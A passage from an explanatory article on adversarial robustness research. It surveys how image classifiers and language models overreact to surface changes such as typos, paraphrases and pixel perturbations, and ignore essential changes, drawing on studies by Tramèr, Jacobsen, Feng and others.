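A non-robust feature could be an artefact of the collection unrelated to the animal, like the light in the finch pictures, or a small piece of something people do recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features are of the second kind, and give a cat's whiskers and a dog's nose as examples. A network may respond to a few pixels of texture at the edge of the nose. Those pixels predict "dog" well because they usually appear with the rest of the dog, but a perturbation can imitate or erase them without visibly altering the animal.

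To test this, they combined the two methods of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on images with labels that look wrong, so that the networks should learn only non-robust features. They then rebuilt the test images so that only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would do no better than guessing on these images.

On CIFAR-10, when adversarially trained networks were used to rebuild the images, the network trained with random labels classified 21% to 23% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The stricter control, with fixed replacement labels, reached only 11% to 14%. On the nine animal groups, the same control reached 22% to 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. These results are evidence that the two sorts of feature are entangled, but on CIFAR-10 the effect under the stricter control is small. The test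 is also valid only if rebuilding an image adds no faint patterns that match the label, which neither team could check directly.

The size of the effect also depends on the details of training. On normal CIFAR-10 test images, their two networks scored 46.8% and 21.9%, well below the 63.3% and 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. Both scores are still above chance, so the main finding holds, but the higher figures should not be taken as fixed properties of CIFAR-10.

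If Springer and colleagues are right, a perturbation that looks meaningless may alter the same evidence people use to recognise an animal, but in pieces too small for them to notice. It would then be harder to remove non-robust features without losing some of that evidence.

### Changes to shape, position, texture and colour

The features in these experiments are non-robust to changes in pixel values within a set limit. Many surface changes go far beyond any such limit. Moving a dog to the other side of the picture changes almost every pixel, but the picture still shows a dog.

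Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, produced changes of this kind with BigGAN, a network that generates photographs in a series of steps, or layers. The numbers in the early layers control large-scale properties such as an object's shape, while those in the later layers control finer properties such as texture. Dunn and colleagues searched for small changes to these numbers that made a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. One classifier labelled a Pomeranian as a lobster after its fur changed colour and the glints in its eyes and nose faded. A sea snake was classified as a crossword after it moved and the sea floor became rougher.

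People checked the pictures, and Dunn and colleagues excluded any that no longer showed the original object. The check matters because no limit on the size of these alterations guarantees that they are only surface changes. In one case, the classifier labelled an altered picture of a tent "terrier", partly because the alteration had added what Dunn and colleagues call "a suspiciously dog-shaped rock formation". A classifier that responds to the rock is not obviously misreading the picture, even if "tent" is still the better answer.

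The search succeeded on more than 80% of the images for each of the four classifiers tested, two with ordinary training and two with adversarial training against pixel perturbations. The table gives the average size of the alteration needed to produce the error, so a higher number means a more robust classifier. The units differ between kinds of alteration, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

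| Classifier | All layers | Early layers (coarse changes) | Middle layers | Late layers (fine changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4, ordinary training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, first version | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training, second version | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Adversarial training against pixel changes made ResNet-50 less robust only to coarse changes of this sort, although Dunn and colleagues call it "counterproductive" for such changes in general. Coarse changes misled the adversarially trained versions when they were about a third as large as those needed to mislead the ordinary network. But the trained versions withstood much larger fine changes, and also larger changes when the search could use all layers at once. Dunn and colleagues suggest that adversarial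 training makes fine detail unreliable as evidence, so these networks have to rely more on large-scale features and are harmed more when those features change.

### How robust image classifiers are now

Images that a model got wrong before any attack also lower its robust accuracy, but those errors are not over-sensitivity. The attack changed the answer for about one in five of the images that the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison had got right.

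The ImageNet results are worse, even with a limit half as large (an ℓ∞ size of 4/255). Across 30 adversarially trained models, average accuracy was 73.12% on unaltered images and 46.69% under attack, so the attack changed more than a third of the correct answers. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the averages for 38 models were 66.61% and 32.12%. These figures describe typical models rather than the best ones, and the models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

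Robust models are also still less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which scored 99.5%. On ImageNet, adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. The theory of non-robust features predicts this gap, since a model that doesn't use these features loses real evidence about unaltered images.

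### Typing errors in questions to language models

Text edits have no agreed measure of size like the norm of a pixel perturbation, so researchers usually make ordinary edits and check that the question still has the same answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) edited six sets of multiple-choice questions by introducing typos, padding the questions with spaces or quotation marks, adding irrelevant context and paraphrasing. A language model judged samples of every kind of edit, and three experts also checked the edits most likely to damage the meaning. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the edited question kept all the information needed to answer it.

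The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost to the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over the six sets. "Word-level" edits include typing errors, split or merged words and missing small words such as "the".

| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
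| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each figure is for the worst edit of its type, so a typical edit does less harm. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only about 2%. The two commercial models date from 2025, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. But when Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its average loss from word-level edits barely fell, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

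Larger models handle padding much better than small ones in this comparison, but typing errors and similar edits affect all of them. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) found no clear link between size and resistance to typing errors among open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The largest drop on MMLU was 10.6%, for the small model Phi-3.5-mini, but two of the smallest models did slightly better on a harder version of the test when the questions contained errors.

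### Paraphrases and synonyms

The table may understate the effect of paraphrase, which looks nearly harmless in most rows. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest it may have put the questions into standard wording that is easier for models to answer. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and after a paraphrase it gets 10 of those wrong but 9 of the others right. Its accuracy falls by one point, although 19 answers have changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

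Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how paraphrasing affects both average accuracy and the verdicts on individual questions. They gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from four collections of factual and mathematical problems, and removed randomness from how the models produced answers. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording (such as correct or incorrect) differed from the most common verdict across the paraphrases. For up to 47% of questions, at least two wordings received different verdicts.

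Only the losses among these changes are over-sensitivity. The gains show that a model can fail on one wording and still be able to answer the question, so a single test may also underestimate it. Some of the instability may come from paraphrases that changed the question. Human judges agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, depending on the collection, asked exactly the same thing, so such paraphrases are too few to explain the highest rates. None of the models was newer than GPT-4.1 or Qwen 3, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

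Rewording a question can also change a model's answer when the evidence is in a picture. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, and counted how often a paraphrase reversed the answer while the image stayed the same. GPT-5-mini reversed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 22.8%. These rates come from 500 questions selected because they had caused many reversals across models, so they are a poor guide to how often reversals happen with ordinary questions, but the comparison between kinds of paraphrase is more informative. Replacing single words, such as with a synonym, caused the fewest reversals, and changing how a question framed the presence or absence of a finding caused the most, even though the meaning stayed the same.

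All these tests can compare answers because the answers are short. It is harder to tell whether a summary or an explanation has changed in meaning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, point out that a typing error or a synonym in the request can leave most of the reply's wording intact but change a medical condition, number or conclusion. A score for overall similarity would miss this, so they compare the two replies segment by segment and give most weight to the segments whose meaning has changed most.

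## Why essential changes can leave a trained classifier's answer unmoved

Ordinary training can produce over-invariance for the same reason it produces over-sensitivity. It rewards a classifier for giving the right label, so one that can already get the label from one feature gains almost nothing by learning a second.

### One sufficient feature

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed this with an altered version of MNIST. They added one pixel to the left edge of every training digit, in a different place for each class. A network could then infer the label from either the pixel or the digit.

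Classifiers are usually trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. Each training step raises the correct label's score in proportion to 1 − p. A new network that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits has p = 0.1, so this factor is 0.9. Once the pixel alone has brought p to 0.99, the factor is 0.01. The network then learns anything further about the shapes of the digits at about a ninetieth of the original rate.

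Two networks of different designs learned to label these training images without error. When the researchers removed the pixel, one network mislabelled 73.80% of the digits and the other 57.09%. Random guessing would mislabel 90%, so both networks had learned something about the digits. But the second design mislabels only 0.39% of test digits when trained on ordinary MNIST, so the pixel had kept it from learning most of what it could have.

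Removing the pixel is a surface change because a 3 without it is still a 3, so these errors are cases of over-sensitivity. A second version of the experiment shows how the same kind of shortcut leads to over-invariance. During training, each class of digit had its own type of background texture, but the test images paired digits and textures at random. A network that used only the texture would be right about 10% of the time by chance, and one of the networks tested was right 12.17% of the time.

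Suppose such a network is given a 3 on the texture that belonged to the 7s and classifies it as a 7. If a tester compares this image with a 3 on its usual texture, only the surface has changed, yet the answer is different. The same image also differs from a 7 on the same texture, this time in the digit itself, but the answer stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that once the size of the change is unlimited, one misclassified input can illustrate either failure, depending on which original the tester compares it with.

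A network can ignore some of the relevant information even when nobody has planted a shortcut in its training data. In an artificial problem called adversarial spheres, a classifier must tell whether a point lies on a small sphere or a large one. The correct answer depends on the point's distance from the centre, and every coordinate contributes to that distance. With 100 coordinates and radii of 1 and 10, a classifier that ignores the last coordinate still uses coordinates that account for about 99% of the squared distance for a typical point, so it almost never makes a mistake on ordinary test points. But changing only the ignored coordinate can move a point from the small sphere to the large one without changing the classifier's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues built such a classifier and confirmed that it could reach perfect accuracy, then fall to chance after such moves. They also cite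 an earlier finding that trained networks ignored up to 60% of the relevant dimensions in this problem while scoring almost perfectly.

### Keeping the scores and replacing the rest

To find out what a trained image classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, in which every image produces a different code and every code leads back to exactly one image. Most networks lose information at each layer, so nobody can work backwards from the output to the image. In the invertible network, an image of a digit, represented by 784 numbers, becomes a code of 784 numbers. Ten of these are the class scores, which determine the answer, and the other 774 don't affect it.

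The researchers then combined the codes of two images:

1. They ran the first image through the network and kept its class scores.
2. They ran a second image, usually of another class, through the same network and kept the rest of its code.
3. They joined the two parts and ran the network backwards to obtain a new image.

The new image has exactly the same class scores as the first, so the network gives it the same answer with the same confidence, but to a human it looks like the second image. The method worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, where all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same while the picture changed to show something else. The researchers call the new image a metamer of the first, a term for physically different inputs that an observer or a model represents as the same.

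A classifier that turns 784 numbers into ten must give many different images the same scores. This is harmless if those images differ only on the surface, but the experiment shows that they also include clear pictures of other classes. The evidence is incomplete, because the paper displays examples of these pictures but does not report how often human judges assigned them to the new class.

Jacobsen and colleagues got similar results with a standard ResNet-152, which suggests that the fault is not peculiar to the invertible network. They could not run the ResNet backwards, so they adjusted one image in small steps until its 1,000 scores nearly matched those of another image. The invertible network was also about as accurate as common designs, with an error rate on ImageNet of 29.50%, against 30.43% for ResNet-18 and 24.70% for ResNet-50. None of these networks had been trained to resist small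 perturbations. Such training can be a separate cause of over-invariance.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) extended the finding to other common image models. Its method moves an image towards a chosen target, making only changes that leave the model's confidence almost constant. For arbitrary pairs of images, the result was nearly identical to the target, yet the model remained as confident in its original answer. Confidence also stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the starting image and the result, so these inputs are not isolated.

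### A loss that penalises unused evidence

The invertible network kept the information that it did not use for its answer. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to identify digits using only the part of the code that the first classifier did not use. It was wrong on 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the first classifier's class scores.

Information theory explains why ordinary training tolerates this. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits that B reveals about A. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Because the code preserves the whole image, the information in the image splits into two parts, and the split can be made in two ways:

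- I(label; image) = I(label; scores) + I(label; rest, given scores)
- I(label; image) = I(label; rest) + I(label; scores, given rest)

If the scores and the rest of the code each identify every digit, both lines become 3.32 = 3.32 + 0. Cross-entropy training raises only the first term of the first line. Once that term reaches its maximum, moving the remaining evidence into the scores does not improve the training objective.

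The proposed remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, works on the second line. The second classifier is trained to predict the label from the rest of the code, while the main network is trained both to classify and to make that prediction fail. If it fails completely, I(label; rest) is zero and the scores must hold all the evidence about the label. A further term pushes the two parts of the code to vary independently. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the scores then keep everything the training images revealed about the label, even if the images change. The proof assumes that the rest of the code does not become informative about the label again and that the two parts do not reveal more together than separately.

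The table compares the invertible network's error rates under the two losses.

| Test | Ordinary loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits, from the class scores | 0.39% | 0.38% |
| Ordinary digits, from the rest of the code | 0.34% | 27.70% |
| Digits without the extra pixel | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| Digits with random textures | 73.71% | 59.99% |

The new loss did not reduce accuracy on ordinary digits, and combining the codes of two images now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. But more than 72% of digits could still be identified from the rest of the code, so the proof's condition was not met. The paper reports improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points on the last two tests, but it compares the new loss with a different network, the ResNet. When the network is kept the same, the gains are about 22 and 14 points, and the network trained with the new loss still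 mislabels more than a third of the digits without the pixel.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* that nobody had reported how the loss affects resistance to small perturbations. They tried a more direct remedy, retraining an ordinary digit classifier on 500 digits that a program had altered to look like other digits, with labels from ten human judges. This did not help, as accuracy on 100 hand-edited digits fell from 80.0% to 77.9%. When they instead gave the altered digits their original labels, which teaches the classifier to ignore the edits, accuracy fell to 25.9% on the hand-edited digits and 7.9% on unaltered digits.

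### A classifier that reads only the word "not"

A single word can be enough to classify a text, much as the pixel was enough to classify an image in shiftMNIST. In an invented test set of 100 short product reviews, 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable, "not" appears in 45 of the unfavourable reviews and 4 of the favourable ones. A classifier that answers "unfavourable" when a review contains "not", and "favourable" otherwise, gets 45 + 46 = 91 reviews right.

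Now someone reverses the meaning of every review without adding or removing "not". "This kettle did not work" becomes "This kettle did not disappoint", and "I love this lamp" becomes "I hate this lamp". The classifier repeats all its earlier answers, so its accuracy drops from 91% to 9%. The 91 answers that were right are now wrong, each a case of over-invariance, and the other 9 are now right only by accident. On the two sets together, it gets 100 of 200 right, the same as guessing.

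The choice of edits can make a classifier appear to understand negation. If the editor reverses each review by inserting or deleting "not", so that "This kettle works" becomes "This kettle does not work", the classifier changes its answer every time.

Niven and Kao (2019) reported in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* that BERT, then a leading language model, scored 77% on a test of understanding arguments, three points below the average for untrained people. They traced the whole result to statistical cues in the wording, of which "not" was the strongest, as *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) notes. On a version of the test without that bias, BERT did no better than chance.

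### Questions cut down to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, looked for ignored words by deleting them. Their method, input reduction, estimates how much the model's confidence in its answer would fall without each word, removes the word that matters least, and repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same. They applied it to one model for each of three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and judging whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI).

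On average, about two words of a SQuAD or VQA question remained, and one or two words of an SNLI sentence. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla's experiments. When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

The researchers took 200 examples per task that the models had got right, and gave the full versions to one group of people and the reduced versions to another. People could not answer from the reduced versions as the models had. SQuAD scores use F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

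| Task | People, full input | People, reduced input |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 76.40% | 27.66% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.40% | 52.66% |
| SNLI, sentence contradicts | 76.20% | 60.60% |

The models were equally accurate on both versions by design, because the method stops before the answer changes. Some fragments seem to have kept a real clue, since the 60.60% in the last row is well above the one in three expected from guessing.

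The reduced question "did" has no correct answer, so a model that answers it with 91% confidence has clearly gone wrong. Its fault is unjustified confidence, as with Borji's noise-like pictures, rather than over-invariance. The questions below show the difference, using a paragraph from Feng and colleagues' work. In that paragraph, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility before the Super Bowl and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The first and last questions are from Feng and colleagues, and the other two are added for comparison.

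| Question | Correct answer | If the model answers "Stanford University" |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Stanford University | Right |
| Where did the Panthers practice for the Super Bowl? | San Jose State practice facility | Over-invariance |
| Where did the Jets practice for the Super Bowl? | "No answer", if the task allows it | Over-invariance |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | None | Unjustified confidence |

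The model gave the same answer, with only slightly less confidence, when "Broncos" was removed. It would probably also fail to change its answer after the change to "Panthers", but only testing it on the second question would confirm this.

The third question is well formed, but a reader can tell that the paragraph doesn't answer it. Whether "no answer" counts as a correct label depends on the task. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2018) made it one by adding more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, and a system that had scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one. If a task doesn't let the model decline, the model has to choose an answer, and a tester can only object to the model's confidence.

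Feng and colleagues tried to correct that confidence by training the models further, rewarding them for spreading their probability evenly over the possible answers when given a reduced input. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.27 words to 4.97, and people's scores on these questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. The models therefore needed more of the question to settle on an answer, but these measurements don't show whether they would respond to a change from one team's name to another's.

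### Questions that still make sense

Fragments are weak evidence of over-invariance because it is unclear what a model should do with them. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* and altered complete questions instead. They replaced a name with another of the same type, or a word with another of the same part of speech, and searched for changes after which the model assigned a higher probability to its original answer. A version of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 correctly answered "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with 98% probability. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline", it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

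In their largest search, the researchers found such an alteration for 54.7% of questions by replacing names and for about 95% by replacing other words. Some alterations were invalid because they were ungrammatical or didn't change the correct answer. When the researchers inspected 100 successful alterations of each kind, 84% of the name changes and 51% of the word changes were valid. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate that the search found valid alterations for 46% of questions by changing names and 48% by changing other words. Both are worst-case rates, because the search could try hundreds of replacements per question and needed only one to succeed.

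The researchers also tested directly whether a sufficient feature causes the problem. They trained BERT on paragraphs that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "How many" question. The model could then succeed by picking out the number without reading the rest of the question. Its F1 score was 48.0 on paragraphs with several numbers, but 80.5 when the researchers mixed the data so that training and test paragraphs were alike. The mixing also changed the test questions, so the two scores are not perfectly comparable, but the gap is large and in the direction the explanation predicts. Adding altered questions labelled "no answer" to the one-number training set raised the score from 48.0 to 58.9.

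The same kind of addition worked better against the original search. It cut the rate for name changes from 54.7% to 18.9% and left the overall F1 score at 76.5, but the score fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable questions and rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable ones. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, had a rate of 34.5% without any special training.

*Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) slightly changed the meaning of the paragraph instead of the question, using words such as "almost" or "didn't". Models scored only 17% to 20% on average, depending on the training dataset, and 26% on explicit negation, the easiest kind of change. Such expressions occurred in 5% to 22% of the training paragraphs, so the models had seen enough examples. The study's explanation is that models don't learn to use these words unless training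 encourages it.

### Sentences with their words scrambled

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, tested whether models that judge the relation between two sentences use word order. They made 100 scrambled versions of each pair, moving every word from its original place. RoBERTa labelled 90.6% of the normal pairs correctly, and for 98.7% of pairs it gave the original label to at least one scrambled version. The 98.7% figure is weak evidence that RoBERTa ignores word order, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly give the original label at least once in 100 attempts.

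A better measure is how often scrambling left the label unchanged for pairs that the model originally got right. The average was 70.7%, compared with 33% for random guessing and 100% for a model that ignores word order. Two experts labelled 200 scrambled pairs and got 58.1% and 37.8% of them right. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly when scrambled, so its perfect score on them doesn't show how it compares with people in general.

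Entailment is "technically undefined" for scrambled sentences, as Sinha and colleagues say, so the 70.7% mostly measures unjustified answers. When they trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled text, the share of pairs with at least one accepted version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal pairs. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained models to label scrambled text "invalid". With that label, nonsense has a correct answer, so a model that keeps its original answer has missed an essential change.

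Later work on larger language models makes scrambling harder to interpret. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) gave models two facts from which to answer a question and shuffled all the words within each fact. The models did almost as well as before. They may have been matching words without regard to structure, but the study also considers whether they worked out the original order first. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) found that moving 5% of the words by up to five places lowered accuracy by only 0.6%. People can usually read text with so few words out of place, and models should be able to as well.

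Exchanging two nouns can change a sentence's meaning while keeping it grammatical, so the model has no scrambled word order to restore. "The doctor paid the lawyer" follows from itself, but "The lawyer paid the doctor" does not follow from it. If the model still answers that the second sentence follows, it has missed an essential change.

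## Whether resisting surface changes makes models miss essential ones

Ordinarily trained classifiers already miss some essential changes, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that training them to withstand small perturbations makes them miss more. They support this with a logical argument about the limit on a perturbation's size and an experiment on handwritten digits. The logical argument holds only for limits above a certain size. Only experiments can show whether smaller limits also do harm, and the experimental results are mixed.

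### The choice of a limit

The argument has three steps.

1. An engineer who wants a stable classifier chooses a distance, such as the ℓ2 size of a change, and a limit, ε. The training then rewards the classifier for giving the same answer to an input x and to everything within ε of it.
2. For some x, the distance disagrees with the labelling oracle. An essential change turns x into x₂ and a surface change turns it into x₁, but x₁ is farther from x than x₂ is.
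3. If ε is too small to reach x₂, it is also too small to reach x₁, so the classifier remains free to change its answer at x₁. If ε is large enough to reach x₂, a classifier that keeps its answer everywhere within the limit gives x₂ the label of x, which is over-invariance.

The handwritten 3 is such an input, because the edit that turns it into a 5 has a smaller ℓ2 size than a shift of every pixel that leaves it readable. Tramèr and colleagues give similar pairs for photographs. In one, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an ℓ2 size of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They expect such pairs in any collection that contains small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

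The third step proves harm only when the limit ε is large enough to reach the nearest essential change, at a distance that Tramèr and colleagues call ε*(x). Over-invariance is then certain wherever the classifier is as stable as the engineer wanted. With a smaller limit, the classifier may still get x₁ right, since it may have learned the answer from other training images. The distance ε*(x) also varies between inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues, in their earlier version of the digit study, found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others, so a single ε can be too large for one image and needlessly small for another.

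The argument also does not show that stability and responsiveness conflict in general. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two are separate in a linear system. Suppose a system multiplies one input number by 100 and another by 0. It overreacts to tiny changes in the first number and ignores every change in the second. An engineer can fix only the first fault by lowering the 100 to 1, or fix both by also raising the 0 to 1. The conflict arises when the engineer requires the system to be stable under changes that matter, as happens with a badly chosen distance.

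### What a perfect distance would have to do

An obvious remedy, a better distance, is hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle O if, for every input x, dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever x₁ has the same label as x and x₂ has a different one. A single set of three inputs that violates this condition is enough for distance-oracle misalignment. Their Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with O.

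Suppose somebody has an aligned distance for digits and stores ten correctly labelled images, one for each numeral. When a new image arrives whose true label is 3, they measure its distance from each stored image. Only the stored 3 shares its label, so by the definition of an aligned distance, the stored 3 is the nearest. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the nearest stored image, is therefore right about every digit that anyone could write.

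Conversely, a classifier f that is always right gives an aligned distance. The distance between two images is 0 if f gives them the same label and 1 if it does not. Since f is always right, images of the same class are at distance 0 and images of different classes are at distance 1, so the distance is aligned. Anyone who has either an aligned distance or a classifier that is always right can therefore easily build the other.

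However, the definition is much stricter than a useful limit requires. It compares x with every member of its class, including images nobody would describe as altered versions of x. A thin 3 in one corner of the picture must be closer to a thick 3 in the opposite corner than to a copy of itself with 20 pixels changed to make a 5. But an engineer can treat the thick 3 as a separate test item with its own small limit. Around each item, the engineer needs only a range within which every change is a surface change, and any ε below ε*(x) provides one. Tramèr and colleagues accept that if every perturbation within ε preserves the label, over-invariance can occur only beyond ε.

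Lemma 4 therefore gives reason to doubt that one simple distance with one limit could include all surface changes and no essential ones. It does not rule out a cautious limit that includes only some surface changes and still excludes essential ones. The lemma also concerns perfect alignment, and an imperfect distance may be useful for the same reason an imperfect classifier is.

### Features that are too robust

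An excessive perturbation limit can reward wrong answers, but it hardly reduces accuracy on ordinary MNIST test images. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with overly robust features, a counterpart to non-robust features. An overly robust feature predicts the label in the collected data and survives large perturbations, but does not determine the true label.

They illustrate the idea with an artificial problem. Each input consists of two numbers and some weak features, omitted here, that play the same part as the pixels in the finch pictures. The first number, x₁, is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1, and in the world at large it is almost unrelated to the label. But people assembling a dataset tend to leave out unusual examples, which can make an irrelevant feature more predictive. In the collected data, x₂ agrees with the label with probability (1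 + 1/(1 + α))/2, where α is small. For α = 0.1, this is about 95.5%.

If perturbations can change each number by up to 0.6, they can move x₁ from +0.5 to −0.1, which changes the true label, but can only lower x₂ from +1 to +0.4, which doesn't change its sign. The table compares a classifier that uses the sign of x₁ with one that uses the sign of x₂. It ignores a small number of labelling mistakes that the original model includes.

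| Classifier | Unaltered inputs | Worst perturbation, original labels | Worst perturbation, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses x₁ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uses x₂ | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

Adversarial training is meant to raise robust accuracy, shown in the third column, so it would favour x₂. Yet an attacker can make the second classifier wrong every time by reversing x₁ whenever the classifier is right. If the limit is 0.4, no perturbation can reverse x₁, so the first classifier scores 100% in every column and training would no longer favour x₂.

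Tramèr and colleagues give a possible example from MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. They presume that this number is a poor guide to whether a shape is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, even under perturbations of 0.4. MNIST's digits are also centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so even an endless supply of them might contain none of the faint or halfway shapes that would correct a classifier's mistake.

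Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple classifier that is robust in this misleading way. It rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, rounding barely reduces accuracy and erases most perturbations smaller than 0.5. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a brightness of 0.4, a person sees a 4 with some faint lines, while rounding removes the new strokes, so the classifier receives the same image as before and still outputs 1.

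### The experiment with digits

To test whether real classifiers behave like this, Tramèr and colleagues needed small edits that change what people see. For the ℓ0 edits, a program took a test digit and looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing for rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to six pixels, and some stretching and slanting. It divided the pixels that differed into groups and tried changing only some groups. An image-generating network then helped pick the version that looked most like the new class. The successful edits changed 25.9 of the 784 pixels on average.

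For the ℓ∞ edits, the program blended the test digit with a digit from another class while keeping every pixel within 0.3 or 0.4 of its original value. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Each of the 40 judges then classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered.

| Edit | Share of labels changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
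| ℓ∞ of 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The figure of 55 new labels may be too high, because the counts for the 100 digits add up to 107. The paper reports that people agreed on a new label for 55, kept the old one for 34 and reached no consensus on 18. The text of the earlier version by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48 new labels, which brings the total to 100, although its table also has 55%. The 55 may include digits for which a new label won the most votes but fell short of the 70% threshold.

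The gap between 37% and 88% is more important because it shows that a program's failure to find an essential change within a limit is poor evidence that none exists. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 is also very large for these images. It allows ink to fade from 1 to 0.6 and blank paper to darken from 0 to 0.4, and a limit of 0.5 would allow every digit to become the same uniform grey.

The researchers next compared the classifiers' answers with the new labels, using only the edits that had changed people's judgement. The table shows the results for the ℓ0 edits and ordinary robust accuracy against attacks that may change 25 pixels. ABS is a classifier that uses analysis by synthesis, and Binary-ABS is a variant for black-and-white images.

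| Classifier | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels | Agreement with people on essential changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 80% |
| ℓ0-Sparse, built to resist ℓ0 changes | 45% | 38% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 0% | 56% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 of 2 | 40% | 27% |

Every robust classifier agreed with people less often than the ordinary one. Among the robust classifiers, however, agreement did not always fall as robustness rose. ABS resisted the attack slightly better than the classifier in the last row, yet agreed with people about twice as often. The classifiers also differ in design, so the table alone cannot show that robustness caused the disagreement.

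Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with the same design to resist perturbations up to different ℓ∞ limits, from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger limits resisted perturbations better but agreed with people less often about the edited digits. Even networks trained with limits of 0.1 or below did worse on these edits than an undefended network. A network that resists every change within a limit must miss any essential change that small. That argument alone does not explain the result, because these edits were larger than the perturbations the networks had learned to resist.

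A network trained with a limit of 0.3 was right on 92% of digits under attacks of that size, but on only 7% when the attacks could reach 0.4. Its resistance to surface changes therefore stopped at the limit, while its tendency to ignore essential changes continued beyond it. The artificial problem with x₁ and x₂ does not explain this, since a limit below 0.5 does no harm in that problem.

### A correct proof about the wrong answer

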